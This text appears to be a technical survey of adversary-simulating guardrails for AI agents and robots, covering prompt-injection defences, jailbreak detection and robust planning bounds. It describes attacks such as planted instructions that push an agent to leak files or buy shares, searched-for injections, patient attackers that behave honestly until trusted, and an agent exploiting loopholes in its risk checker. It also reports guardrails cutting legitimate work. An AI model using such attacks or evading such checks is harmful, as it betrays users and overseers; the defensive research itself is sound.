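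In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called VANGUARD to write a short forecast of the rest of the task before judging the current step. In training, half of the forecast's reward depended on how well it matched what happened next, and half on whether it helped the model reach the right verdict. Across four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes was 7.1% with VANGUARD, compared with 23.0% for six other defences and 39.7% with no guardrail. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks with or without VANGUARD.

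Xiong and colleagues also measured how much the forecast contributes. On three of the benchmarks, the failure rate was 12.3% without the forecast, 7.2% with it, and 5.2% when they gave the guardrail the true future instead. The forecast therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of knowing what would happen.

The largest gain came on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks while planning. VANGUARD cut the failure rate to 7.5%, compared with 32.3% for the next-best defence. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time with VANGUARD and 6.2% with LlamaFirewall, which does not forecast, although LlamaFirewall let the agent finish fewer ordinary tasks. Forecasting therefore seems to help more against an agent's own planning mistakes than against attackers. Xiong and colleagues planted hostile text in simulated tool results only to create training data, and in use VANGUARD forecasts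 one likely future.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies consequence prediction to phone agents. Its guardrail reviews the owner's instruction, then, before every tap, predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. Its world model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. Each check took about 1.7 seconds and 3,400 tokens.

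Yu and colleagues tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their main risk score counts a completed high-risk task four times as heavily as a needless refusal. With the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, the guardrail lowered this score from 0.347 to 0.135. Combining the scores they report at different weightings gives these approximate rates:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed |
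|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 65% |

GPT-5.1 lost more than a quarter of its useful work, so predicting consequences does not by itself prevent over-caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also found that relying more on predictions does not steadily improve safety.

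### Systems that simulate an attacker

Han and Zhu's Purple Agent defends against jailbreaking by searching for hostile moves during a conversation. It protects a chat model that has no tools. In their game, the attacker gains 1 point for a jailbreak and the defender loses 1 point.

The search uses a method from robot motion planning, the rapidly exploring random tree. A program picks a random point, finds the nearest point already in the tree and extends a branch from there towards the new one. In the Purple Agent, the points are prompts, and distance measures how much their meanings differ. After each harmless exchange, the agent generates follow-up prompts that an attacker might try and sends them to the model it is protecting. It stores those that produce a harmful answer, along with any real prompts that have already done so. It then blocks every new prompt very close in meaning to a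 stored one.

Han and Zhu call the defence locally stable when the current prompt is not a jailbreak and

v̄ ≤ v + ε

Here v is the attacker's score for the current prompt (0 if it fails), v̄ is the average score of nearby prompts, and ε is a small tolerance. If 12 of 20 nearby prompts would succeed, v̄ is 0.6, and the defender was lucky that the attacker chose one of the other eight. Han and Zhu call this "fragile safety". If blocking leaves only one successful prompt in 20, v̄ falls to 0.05, and the condition holds for an ε of 0.05.

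An average is a weak test against an attacker who can choose among prompts, because the attacker needs only one that still works. A worst-case condition would instead use the maximum, which would stay at 1 until the defender had blocked all 12 working prompts.

Han and Zhu tested the defence against an attacker that concentrates its search where earlier attempts succeeded. The figures below are the average number of jailbreaks in 100 rounds, over five runs.

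| Protected model | Without the defence | With the Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

In a 200-round test on DeepSeek-V3, jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. The improvement for Llama is small compared with the variation between runs. In the 200-round test, half of the blocks came from simulated attacks and half from jailbreaks that had already happened, so simulation may account for only part of the gain. The test attacker also used the same kind of search as the defence, which makes its moves easier to predict. Han and Zhu do not report how often the Purple Agent blocks ordinary users.

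The Purple Agent can test a simulated prompt on the real model, because a harmful answer does no damage if nobody sees it. But an email agent can't send a confidential file just to find out what happens, so it needs simulated tools.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, simulate both an attacker and an ordinary user. Their system watches for jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a conversation. It works with numbers from inside the language model instead of generating text. One small network predicts how each user message will change the conversation's safety state, and another gives each state a risk score. SafeDream adds up the evidence turn by turn:

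G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

Λ_t is the current turn's risk score on a logarithmic scale, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. The total G stays near zero in an ordinary chat and climbs if the risk remains above normal. SafeDream raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold.

If G is below the threshold but high enough to be suspicious, SafeDream simulates 16 three-turn futures, eight with messages from past attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. It raises an early alarm if G ends much higher, on average, in the attack futures than in the harmless ones. For example, averages of 9 and 3 would mean that an attacker could raise G a lot, while averages of about 4 in both groups would give little reason for an alarm.

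On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer. On the main benchmark, this lead dropped from 1.11 turns to 0.53 when Yan and colleagues removed the simulated futures. When they kept only the attack futures, the false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6%. A likely reason is that three hostile messages in a row can make almost any conversation look dangerous. Comparing the two sets of futures departs from the strict worst-case rule, but here it prevented most false alarms.

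SafeDream's attacker is fairly weak. It draws messages at random instead of choosing the most harmful ones, and the system averages the eight attack futures instead of taking the worst. In return, the simulation takes less than a tenth of a second.

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates hostile conditions for agents with tools, but only to create training data. One language model writes a risky task, and another imitates the tools and returns results that could lead the agent to cause harm. When an evaluator marks an action as unsafe, another model explains the problem, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts its action or the attempts run out. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tune the agent on the accepted actions.

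This raised the share of safe actions in 50 scenarios based on ToolEmu from 32% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 20% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. The method is adversarial training rather than lookahead, so it adds no delay when the agent acts. A runtime guardrail for the email agent would need a similar tool simulator, with an attacker model choosing what the tools return.

### What a few simulated attacks can miss

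Suppose 5% of the hostile documents that an attacker model writes would make the email agent leak a file. If the guardrail tries ten of them and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is

(1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.60

The guardrail would therefore approve a dangerous plan about 60% of the time.

| Share of simulated attacks that succeed | Chance that 10 all miss | Chance that 50 all miss | Number needed to miss at most 1% of the time |
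|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | About 0.001% | 21 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 90 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 459 |

If one simulation takes two seconds, running 90 in sequence takes three minutes. The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume independent samples, whereas an attacker model may keep rewording one trick, as He and colleagues found with red-teaming.

The 5% in this example is the share of the model's samples that work. A real attacker's success rate may be far higher, because an attacker can spend weeks looking for a document that works and then send only that one. As with the robot, a simulated failure is a definite reason to reject the plan, but ten harmless simulations are little evidence that the plan is safe.

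In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated agents trying to obtain private information from other agents by email and messaging. In early experiments, writing many varied attacks and testing them all was neither effective nor efficient, because failed attempts did not improve later ones. They therefore had a language model study earlier conversations and rewrite the attack instructions. Several searches ran in parallel and shared their best discoveries.

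Zhang and Yang's leak score runs from 0% if nothing leaks to 100% if everything leaks in the defending agent's first action. The original attacks scored 3.4%, but after the search, attacks on the same defence scored 76.0%. A guardrail that tried only the original attacks would have rated this defence nearly safe. Zhang and Yang then searched for a better defence, which reduced the score to 2.5%, but a second round of attack searches raised it to 42.2%.

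Such a search can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is too slow to run before every tool call. An email agent could instead store attacks from an earlier search and adapt the most relevant ones to the document it is about to open. Nguyen and colleagues' robot similarly uses an adversary trained in advance and a short rollout at decision time. A stored collection will still miss attacks that nobody has found.

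### When one model plays every part

The easiest way to build the loop is to use one language model, with different instructions, as the agent, the attacker and the judge. Sharing the model makes sense for the simulated agent, because the guardrail has to predict what the real agent would do, and another model may react very differently. The attacks from Zhang and Yang's second search scored 42.2% against GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the search, but only 6.8% against GPT-4.1 with the same defensive instructions. A guardrail that used one of these models to predict the other's behaviour would be very inaccurate.

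The case for having the same model play the attacker is weaker. It may be good at finding its own weaknesses, but it may also fail to recognise some tricks and leave them out. Safety training might also make it refuse to write realistic attacks. In both cases the simulated attacker would be too weak, so the guardrail would approve too many actions.

The judge is the riskiest component to run on the same model as the agent. Suppose 10% of hostile documents fool the agent into causing a leak, and 10% fool the judge into missing one. If their errors are independent, 1% of hostile documents cause a leak that the judge misses. If the same documents fool both, 10% do, and the judge adds no protection.

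Yu and colleagues describe a case in which a note on a phone contained a planted instruction to buy shares, and the agent moved to open a trading app. An ordinary copy of Qwen3-VL, used as the judge, labelled this action safe, but SeerGuard's judge, which they had trained from the same base model, refused it. Different training may therefore be enough to stop models with the same base from making some of the same errors, though this is only one example.

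Asking an agent to review its own actions has mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on their ToolEmu scenarios, the share of safe actions rose from 20% to 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30% to 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell from 34.7% to 26% for GPT-4o and from 38% to 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. There were only about 50 scenarios, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The hostile document can also mislead the judge if the judge reads it. To avoid this, a designer can show the judge only the simulated result, such as the name of the file and the address that received it. For the email agent, ordinary code can then check whether the address is Dana's and whether the file is in the budget folder. The document's wording can't change that code's rules. But code can check only for failures the designer has written down. If the agent might copy payroll figures into the text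 of a permitted message, the guardrail still needs a language model to detect it, preferably a different one from the agent's.

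## Choosing how much power to give the adversary

In the shared-document example, the designer let the attacker write anything in the document but not change the owner's request. If the attacker could also forge the request, no plan would be safe. If it could only misspell words, the first plan would probably pass.

A designer can base the limit on the adversary's power on physics, data, or the result the owner needs. Which of these works depends mainly on whether the adversary represents nature or a person who can adapt.

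### Bounds from physics, law and judgement

The simplest uncertainty set is a range:

D = { d : |d| ≤ d_max }

Nguyen and colleagues' 50-newton limit on pushes is an example. For another, suppose a warehouse robot needs half a second to stop. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 m/s, so a limit based on human physical ability lets a simulated person cover 6 m in that time. If the designer assumes that people in the warehouse move no faster than 2 m/s, the distance is 1 m. The robot can work with the 1 m limit, whereas the 6 m limit would make it stop whenever someone entered the aisle. However, someone running for a door would exceed 2 m/s. Legal limits have the same weakness, since drivers can break the speed limit.

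Christie and Losey, in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, set the limit around a prediction instead. Their robot predicts a person's actions ŵ over the horizon and then considers the worst sequence w that satisfies

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ λ

When λ is near zero, the robot relies on its prediction. In one simulation by Christie and Losey, the robot crossed a space with one to ten people and predicted that each would walk straight to a goal. As λ increased from 0.1 to 5, the robot kept further from people and had fewer collisions, but it took longer paths. The simulation does not establish which value of λ a designer should choose.

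How far a given λ lets the adversary move also depends on the horizon. Suppose the actions are velocities in m/s and each step lasts one second. With λ = 1 and ten steps, the adversary can spread its deviation evenly and end up √10 ≈ 3.2 m from the predicted position. With 40 steps it can end up 6.3 m away, so a designer who lengthens the horizon has to reconsider λ.

A limit around a prediction is also only as good as the prediction. Christie and Losey paired each of three models of human behaviour (ignoring, avoiding or following the robot) with people who behaved in each of those ways. With λ fixed at 1, collisions were generally rarest when the model matched the behaviour.

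### A budget for how many things go wrong

Suppose a delivery robot's route has 100 sections. Each should take 60 seconds but may take up to 10 seconds more or less. If the adversary can delay every section, the robot has to allow 7,000 seconds for a trip that should take 6,000.

In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. The adversary gets a budget Γ and may delay only that many sections. If the n quantities are independent and each is equally likely to miss its estimate in either direction by a given amount, then

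chance that the plan's allowance is too small ≤ exp(−Γ² / 2n)

With 100 sections, a budget of 30 gives a bound of 1.1%, and a budget of 31 gives 0.8%. With a budget of 31, the robot allows 6,310 seconds for the trip. The bound is loose, because even if every section ran exactly 10 seconds early or late, the trip would exceed 6,310 seconds only about 0.1% of the time.

| Uncertain quantities | Budget for a bound below 1% | Share of the total |
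|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 304 | 3.0% |

The method saves nothing with ten quantities and a great deal with thousands, because unrelated errors tend to cancel.

Snow would delay every section on the same day. If it snows on 5% of days and each section then takes 10 seconds longer, at least 5% of trips will exceed the allowance. The designer should treat snow as a separate disturbance with its own limit and use the budget only for the other delays.

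An agent that simulates the trip step by step must also track how much of its budget the adversary has used. Otherwise the adversary starts each section with a full budget and can delay all 100.

### Using data to set the limit

Seo and Bajcsy note that designers either take disturbance limits from experts or estimate them from data, and that limits that are too broad can allow events the real system could never produce. With enough data, a designer can exclude some of those events.

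A confidence set contains every model that fits the observations reasonably well. For the Kullback-Leibler ball, a standard large-sample result gives the radius:

ρ = c / 2n

Here n is the number of observations, and c depends on the confidence level and the number of possible outcomes. For 95% confidence and two outcomes, c is 3.84. The action in the earlier example had a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0. If those percentages came from n observations, the adversary's power would shrink as follows:

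| Observations | ρ | Worst-case chance of the bad outcome | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.10 | 26% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 16% | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 12% | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00019 | 10.6% | 8.9 |

The radius of 0.1 used earlier therefore suits an agent with about 19 observations, although the formula is rough for samples that small. With a thousand possible outcomes, c rises to about 1,074, and the agent needs about 5,400 observations of one action in one state to reach the same radius.

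Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that planning for the worst case within an error tolerance requires approximate knowledge of every transition probability. To get that knowledge, the agent must already have observed every failure state it is supposed to avoid.

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection error to keep the adversary plausible. The adversary may choose only models that a statistician could easily confuse with the nominal one. Given T observations, the statistician picks whichever of the two models makes them more likely. The detection error is the rate of wrong picks, averaged over the case where the nominal model is true and the case where the adversary's model is true. It is 50% when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different.

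QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, derives a formula for random shocks that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the adversary shifts their average by w, the detection error is

p = Φ( −|w| √T / 2 )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 100 observations and a 10% error rate, the largest permitted shift is about 0.26 standard deviations.

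Adding up the observations shows why. Without a shift the total averages 0, and with a shift of 0.256 it averages 25.6. Its standard deviation is 10 in both cases. The statistician sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 12.8, which is 1.28 standard deviations from each, so the total falls on the wrong side 10% of the time.

Even a shift of 0.26 can add up, because the adversary can apply it at every step. Over 100 steps, it would move a robot that never corrects its course by 25.6 units, compared with a typical random drift of 10.

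The detection error rate is also comparable across models, unlike most caution settings. QuantEcon compares two models of household spending, one in which shocks last forever and one in which they fade. A 10% detection error corresponds to a risk-aversion setting of about 34 in the first model and 168 in the second. An economist who used 34 in both would give the second model's adversary so little power that the detection error would be 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

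The 10% error rate is still a convention. With 100 observations, a 5% rate permits a shift of 0.33 and a 20% rate permits 0.17. The calculation also requires a probability distribution for the shocks. For learned world models, designers can use conformal prediction, which sizes the uncertainty set using the model's past errors.

### Why an attacker needs a different limit

Suppose the email agent has handled n requests and none was planted. By a common rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the rate of planted requests is at most 3/n. Forwarding without asking has a higher expected score than asking when that rate is below 3/208. So after about 208 honest requests, an agent that plans for the worst rate in its confidence set will stop asking. An attacker who knows this can send that many honest requests and then ask for the payroll file.

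The confidence set assumes that the next request comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Wind nearly meets this assumption, apart from seasonal changes. The attacker deliberately breaks it when the agent has become most confident.

Detection error fails for the same reason. An attacker who has behaved perfectly so far produces the same data as an honest sender, so the statistician can only guess which one it is. Taken literally, the rule would let the adversary use any model that matches past data, including one in which disaster strikes tomorrow. Hansen and Sargent's method stays usable when the designer considers only distortions that would already have affected the data, such as a steady shift. That restriction is sensible when the uncertainty comes from nature, but it excludes an attacker who behaves well until it is time to attack.

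The designer can ask what attackers are able to do, rather than what they have done. The answers below are illustrative.

| Question | Email agent | What to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker write to? | Incoming mail and documents that outsiders can edit | Any text in those places |
| What can the attacker see? | The agent's replies to outsiders | Attacks that adapt to the replies |
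| What can the attacker spend? | 5,000 trials on a copy of the agent | The best attack from a search of that size |

Write access is the easiest to establish because the designer can look up the permissions. For visibility, He and colleagues assume that attackers know how the defence works. This is the safer assumption, since anyone can buy a commercial agent and study it.

It is easy to underestimate how much an adversary gains from more attempts. If one attack in 1,000 works, a guardrail that tries ten has a 1% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. Zhang and Yang's search made attacks far more successful without giving the attacker access to anything new.

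Permissions are also an imperfect guide, because an attacker may take over a trusted account. The designer can allow for this by setting a budget for how many trusted sources may be hostile. If the agent reads from six trusted sources and at most one is hostile, there are seven cases to simulate. With up to two hostile sources there are 22, and with no limit there are 64. The exponential bound does not apply here, because one attacker may control several sources. The designer has to judge how many separate accounts an attacker could realistically take over.

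A limit based on access stays the same even after 10,000 days without an attack, but changes when somebody connects a new tool or shares another folder. The designer can also reduce the real attacker's power, for example by removing outsiders' permission to edit the document. The main weakness is that the list will omit any route nobody thought of.

### Penalties and risk measures

The limits so far are fixed boundaries. A penalty lets the adversary choose any model but charges it for moving away from the nominal one. If the charge is θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the agent's score is

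min over P of { E_P[V] + θ KL(P, P̂) } = −θ ln E_P̂[ e^(−V/θ) ]

The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure. It contains no adversary, so an agent can get the same protection by computing one average over the nominal model. In the example with outcomes of 10 and 0, setting θ to 8.8 makes the adversary raise the chance of the bad outcome to 26%, as it did with a radius of 0.1. The average outcome is again 7.4, and the penalty adds 0.9, for a score of 8.3.

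QuantEcon shows that the penalised adversary and the entropic formula always lead to the same choices. An adversary with a fixed radius also picks the same worst case if θ matches the radius for the plan being evaluated.

The two settings no longer match when the stakes change. Suppose the good outcome is worth 100 instead of 10. With the radius still at 0.1, the chance of the bad outcome stays at 26% and the average is 74. With θ still at 8.8, the adversary makes the bad outcome almost certain and the score is about 20. A designer who chooses θ on small decisions may therefore get an extremely cautious agent on large ones.

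Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy mention that certain risk measures are also worst-case averages over a set of distributions. For CVaR, the adversary may multiply any nominal probability by up to 1/α:

CVaR_α(V) = min { E_P[V] : P(x) ≤ P̂(x)/α for every outcome x }

Suppose the email agent estimates that 1% of requests are planted. If it maximizes expected value, it forwards, because forwarding averages 7.9 and confirming averages 6.98. With α at 20%, the adversary can raise the rate of planted requests to 5%. Forwarding then averages −0.5 and confirming 6.9, so the agent confirms. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and values near zero give the worst outcome that is possible under the nominal model.

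Both measures start from the nominal probabilities. If the agent estimates the planted rate at 0.01%, multiplying it by five still gives only 0.05%. The measures suit risks whose frequency the designer roughly knows, and designers usually don't know the frequency of attacks.

Repetition also increases the adversary's power. If the agent applies the 20% measure separately at each of ten steps, the adversary can multiply the probability of one unlucky sequence by up to 5^10, or nearly 10 million.

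### Starting from an acceptable result

An owner may find it hard to choose a radius or a value of α but easy to say what result would be good enough. Robust satisficing starts from that result, τ, and picks the action that still achieves it under the largest error:

a* = arg max over a of [ largest r such that min over d in D_r of J( f(s, a, d) ) ≥ τ ]

D_r is an uncertainty set of size r. Yakov Ben-Haim developed a version of this approach under the name info-gap decision theory.

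For the email agent, r is the rate of planted requests and J is the average score per request. Forwarding keeps J at or above τ when 10 − 210r ≥ τ, and confirming does when 7 − 2r ≥ τ.

| Acceptable average | Planted rate that forwarding tolerates | Planted rate that confirming tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 100% | Confirm |
| 6.9 | 1.5% | 5% | Confirm |
| 8 | 0.95% | Never reaches 8 | Forward |

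The agent does not need to know the true rate, and the owner can judge whether a tolerance of 2.4% is acceptable. But the target now determines the agent's choice, as the radius did before, and an owner might not expect a more ambitious target to make the agent less careful. The choice switches at a target average of 6.97, so an owner who asks for 8 gets an agent that forwards files without checking.

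Another problem arises when r measures distance from a nominal estimate, such as a robot's estimate of friction. If that estimate is bad, a plan that tolerates large errors around it may still fail at the true value.

### Planning for the worst credible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that considers several complete theories of how the world works. If one of the theories is correct but nobody knows which, averaging their estimates of harm may hide a justified warning. The highest estimate must be at least as high as the correct theory's.

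Since some theories fit the evidence better than others, the guardrail drops the least credible. It updates the probability of each theory as data arrive, ranks the theories and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. This α is a cut-off for credibility and has nothing to do with the α in CVaR. The estimated risk of action a is

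R(a) = max over credible theories i of P( harm | data, theory i, a )

and the guardrail rejects the action if R(a) exceeds a threshold. The figures below are illustrative.

| Theory | Probability | Ratio to compare with α | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.33 | 1% |
| C | 8% | 0.08 | 20% |
| D | 2% | 0.02 | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 3.8%, so a guardrail that averages the theories and has a 5% threshold would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps theory C, estimates the risk at 20% and rejects the action. With α = 0.1, it drops C, estimates the risk at 1% and allows the action. With α = 0.01, it keeps D as well, and the estimate rises to 90%.

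Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action.

The guardrail test used a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on which of 1,024 equally likely hidden settings the machine had. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so an agent that sought high payouts also risked an explosion. Each version of the guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

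For a guarantee with δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In this test, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so the values that gave a strong guarantee do not seem to have left a useful agent. With middling values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories, and with α near 1, explosions were frequent.

The risk threshold also needs to be set carefully. Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that had access to the true theory, and the machine still exploded often when the threshold allowed a 10% risk per pull. Over 25 pulls, that risk gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

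Cohen and Hutter apply the same idea to the agent itself. Their agent ranks its world models by probability, keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

Here ν is a world model, M_β is the set of models the agent keeps, and V is the expected reward. If the four theories in the table were its world models, the agent would keep A, B and C at a β of 95%, and all four at 99%. The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action. It is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than its cautious plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

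They also prove a limit on unprecedented events, meaning events that have never happened before in the agent's experience. The chance that the agent ever causes a particular one without the mentor's involvement is at most

(1 − β) / (c w)

The weight w is the initial probability of the true world model. The proof uses a twin of that model, identical except that all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. The ratio of the twin's initial probability to the true model's is c. Both models fit the data equally well until the event happens, so this ratio stays at c. If the agent's set contains the twin, any action that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

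Unlike the other methods, this one does not require the designer to describe the event in advance. But if w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be at least 99.99995% to keep the chance below 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. They also say that the method is practical only when the set of world models is very simple. The proof also does not distinguish harmful events from useful ones, so the email agent might leave the owner to write the first message to any new colleague.

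The twin model closely resembles the patient attacker. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% belief that a sender is an attacker who will behave honestly until the 209th message. After 208 honest messages the belief is still 1%, because an honest sender would have written the same messages. A cautious agent with β at 99% keeps the attacker in its set, whereas a confidence set for the attack rate would have shrunk. This works only if the agent considered such an attacker from the start. An attack at message 210 is a separate theory, as is one at 211, and so on, and the agent may have to divide the 1% among them all.

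Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records of harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it make the same predictions until the recording fails, so data from before the failure cannot show which is right. The researchers also list over-caution and loopholes in the risk estimator as unsolved problems. The agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit those loopholes, in which case the designer should treat that agent as an attacker too.

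### A procedure for choosing

A designer can set a separate limit for each thing the adversary controls.

1. Decide whether a person could choose its value. If so, set the limit by access and spending, even if the agent has years of uneventful data.
2. For everything else, try a physical or legal bound. If the agent can still do its job, nothing more elaborate is necessary.
3. If the agent is too cautious because many things go wrong at once in the simulation, separate out common causes such as snow and put a budget on the rest.
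4. If one quantity causes most of the caution and the agent has observed it in the conditions where it will work, use a confidence set. When the doubt concerns the whole model, use detection error.
5. If the losses are recoverable and rough probabilities are available, consider CVaR or a penalty. If the owner can state an acceptable result more easily than a level of risk, use robust satisficing.
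6. If several theories fit the data and a person is available to answer questions, plan for the worst credible theory and send the doubtful cases to that person.
7. Write down whether each limit applies to one step or to the whole rollout. Then halve it and double it. If the agent's decision changes, the limit needs a better justification.

For the email agent, the attacker's access determines what the shared document may contain. A confidence set can cover how often the send command fails, because normally nobody chooses when it fails. If the command starts failing whenever one sender writes, the designer should move those failures to the list of things the attacker controls.

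## Limiting the adversary when the world model is wrong

In a physics engine, a designer can cap the adversary's push at 50 newtons because the engine calculates with forces. A world model trained on video may contain no number for force or friction, and even a hand-written simulator omits some of the real world's details. In both cases the adversary searches a simulation that differs from the real world, so the lookahead can go wrong in three ways.

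| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator allows events that cannot happen | False alarms: the agent rejects safe actions, and its logs contain absurd failures | Keep the adversary close to futures that resemble recorded data |
| The simulator lacks the mechanism of a real failure | Missed alarms: no rollout contains the harm that follows | Add the mechanism, or use a protection that needs no prediction |
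| The simulation starts from a false picture of the present | Plausible rollouts of the wrong situation, which stay wrong when the agent repeats them | Check the important facts before simulating |

### Futures that cannot happen

If a neural network learns to predict a car's next camera image from recordings of ordinary driving, it will still produce predictions for combinations of speed, light and steering that never occurred in the recordings. For a few of these, it may wrongly predict that the car will be two metres to the left a tenth of a second later. Sampling a thousand futures might miss this error, but an adversary that searches for crashes will probably find it, because a sideways jump is a quick way to make the simulated car hit something. If it does, the filter stops the car from driving straight down an empty road.

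Researchers call this model exploitation. A model with a small average error can still be useless for worst-case planning, because the adversary's search concentrates on the largest errors. The agent's fallback policy, if trained in such a model, may also exploit errors by learning an escape that exists only in the simulator, and the filter will then treat a real danger as safe.

RAMBO, an earlier remedy that Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes published in 2022, comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without practising in the real world. It trains the world model itself as the adversary. The model learns to make the agent's policy score badly while still predicting the recorded transitions accurately. The accuracy requirement leaves the model little freedom where there are many recordings, but the model can become pessimistic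 where there are few, so the policy learns to stay near situations that the data cover. RAMBO is not a lookahead method, because this training happens before the agent acts.

### The two limits in LUCID

Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, limits an adversary inside a learned world model. The world model compresses camera images into several hundred numbers, the latent state z. Given z and an action a, it predicts a probability distribution f(z, a) for the next latent state. The distribution is wide if the same action led to different results in the training recordings, perhaps because of oil that the camera could not see.

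Nobody can say which change to these numbers corresponds to a more slippery surface. LUCID's adversary therefore replaces the whole prediction f with another distribution, f_d, subject to two limits:

KL( f_d(z, a), f(z, a) ) ≤ ε

P( s(z′) > c ) ≤ α, where z′ follows f_d(z, a)

The first limit is a Kullback-Leibler ball around the learned dynamics. In the toy car model, the adversary can alter 32 of the numbers, each of which follows a bell curve. Moving the centre of one curve by w standard deviations uses w²/2 of the allowance, ε. With ε = 0.5, the adversary could move one centre by one standard deviation or all 32 by about 0.18 each. Seo and Bajcsy chose this measure because the world model learned its dynamics by minimising the same kind of divergence. Ordinary distance between latent states is a poor guide because two states can be close together even when the robot cannot get from one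 to the other.

The second limit restricts the adversary's use of latent states unlike any in the recordings. A separate network gives each state an outlier score s, which is low for familiar states, and the adversary may put at most a share α of its probability on states that score above c. The ball alone cannot guarantee this limit, because the world model sometimes gives a high probability to a latent state that matches no possible scene.

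### Conformal calibration over whole trajectories

The designer still has to choose ε and c. The classical rules for set size need physical bounds or counts of outcomes, neither of which exists for latent numbers. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors instead:

1. Collect N trajectories that the model has not trained on.
2. At every step, compute the divergence between the model's prediction and the latent state that the next camera image produced.
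3. Keep only the largest divergence from each trajectory.
4. Sort these N values and set ε to the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

For the toy car, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 trajectories and an α of 1%. That makes k = 991, so ε is the tenth-largest value. A new trajectory from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of landing in the first 991. If it does, all its steps lie inside the ball. Applying the same procedure to outlier scores gives c.

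Taking the largest value from each trajectory accounts for the fact that steps within a trajectory are related. A spatula that is slippery at one step is slippery at the next, so 100 steps do not count as 100 independent tests. Using the largest value also makes the guarantee cover the whole trajectory. This matters because a 1% miss rate at each step could add up to a 63% chance of at least one miss over 100 steps.

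### How the adversary and the robot play

With the limits in place, the robot's safety value follows the same kind of backward recursion as the exact methods:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of [ min over f_d of E[ V(z′) ] ] }

Here ℓ is a learned score that is zero or less in failure states, and E averages over next states drawn from the adversary's distribution. No grid can cover this many dimensions, so Seo and Bajcsy train a critic, a safety policy and a disturbance network together, much as Hsu and colleagues did for the five-variable car. The disturbance network receives the world model's prediction and outputs a change to it. Training penalizes the network for exceeding either limit, and a rollout ends when it reaches a state whose outlier score is too high.

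The robot can use the result as a critic filter, like the one Nguyen and colleagues tested, without running rollouts at decision time. Alternatively, the robot's policy can propose several short motions. The trained adversary then attacks each one in a rollout inside the world model, and the robot carries out the motion with the best outcome.

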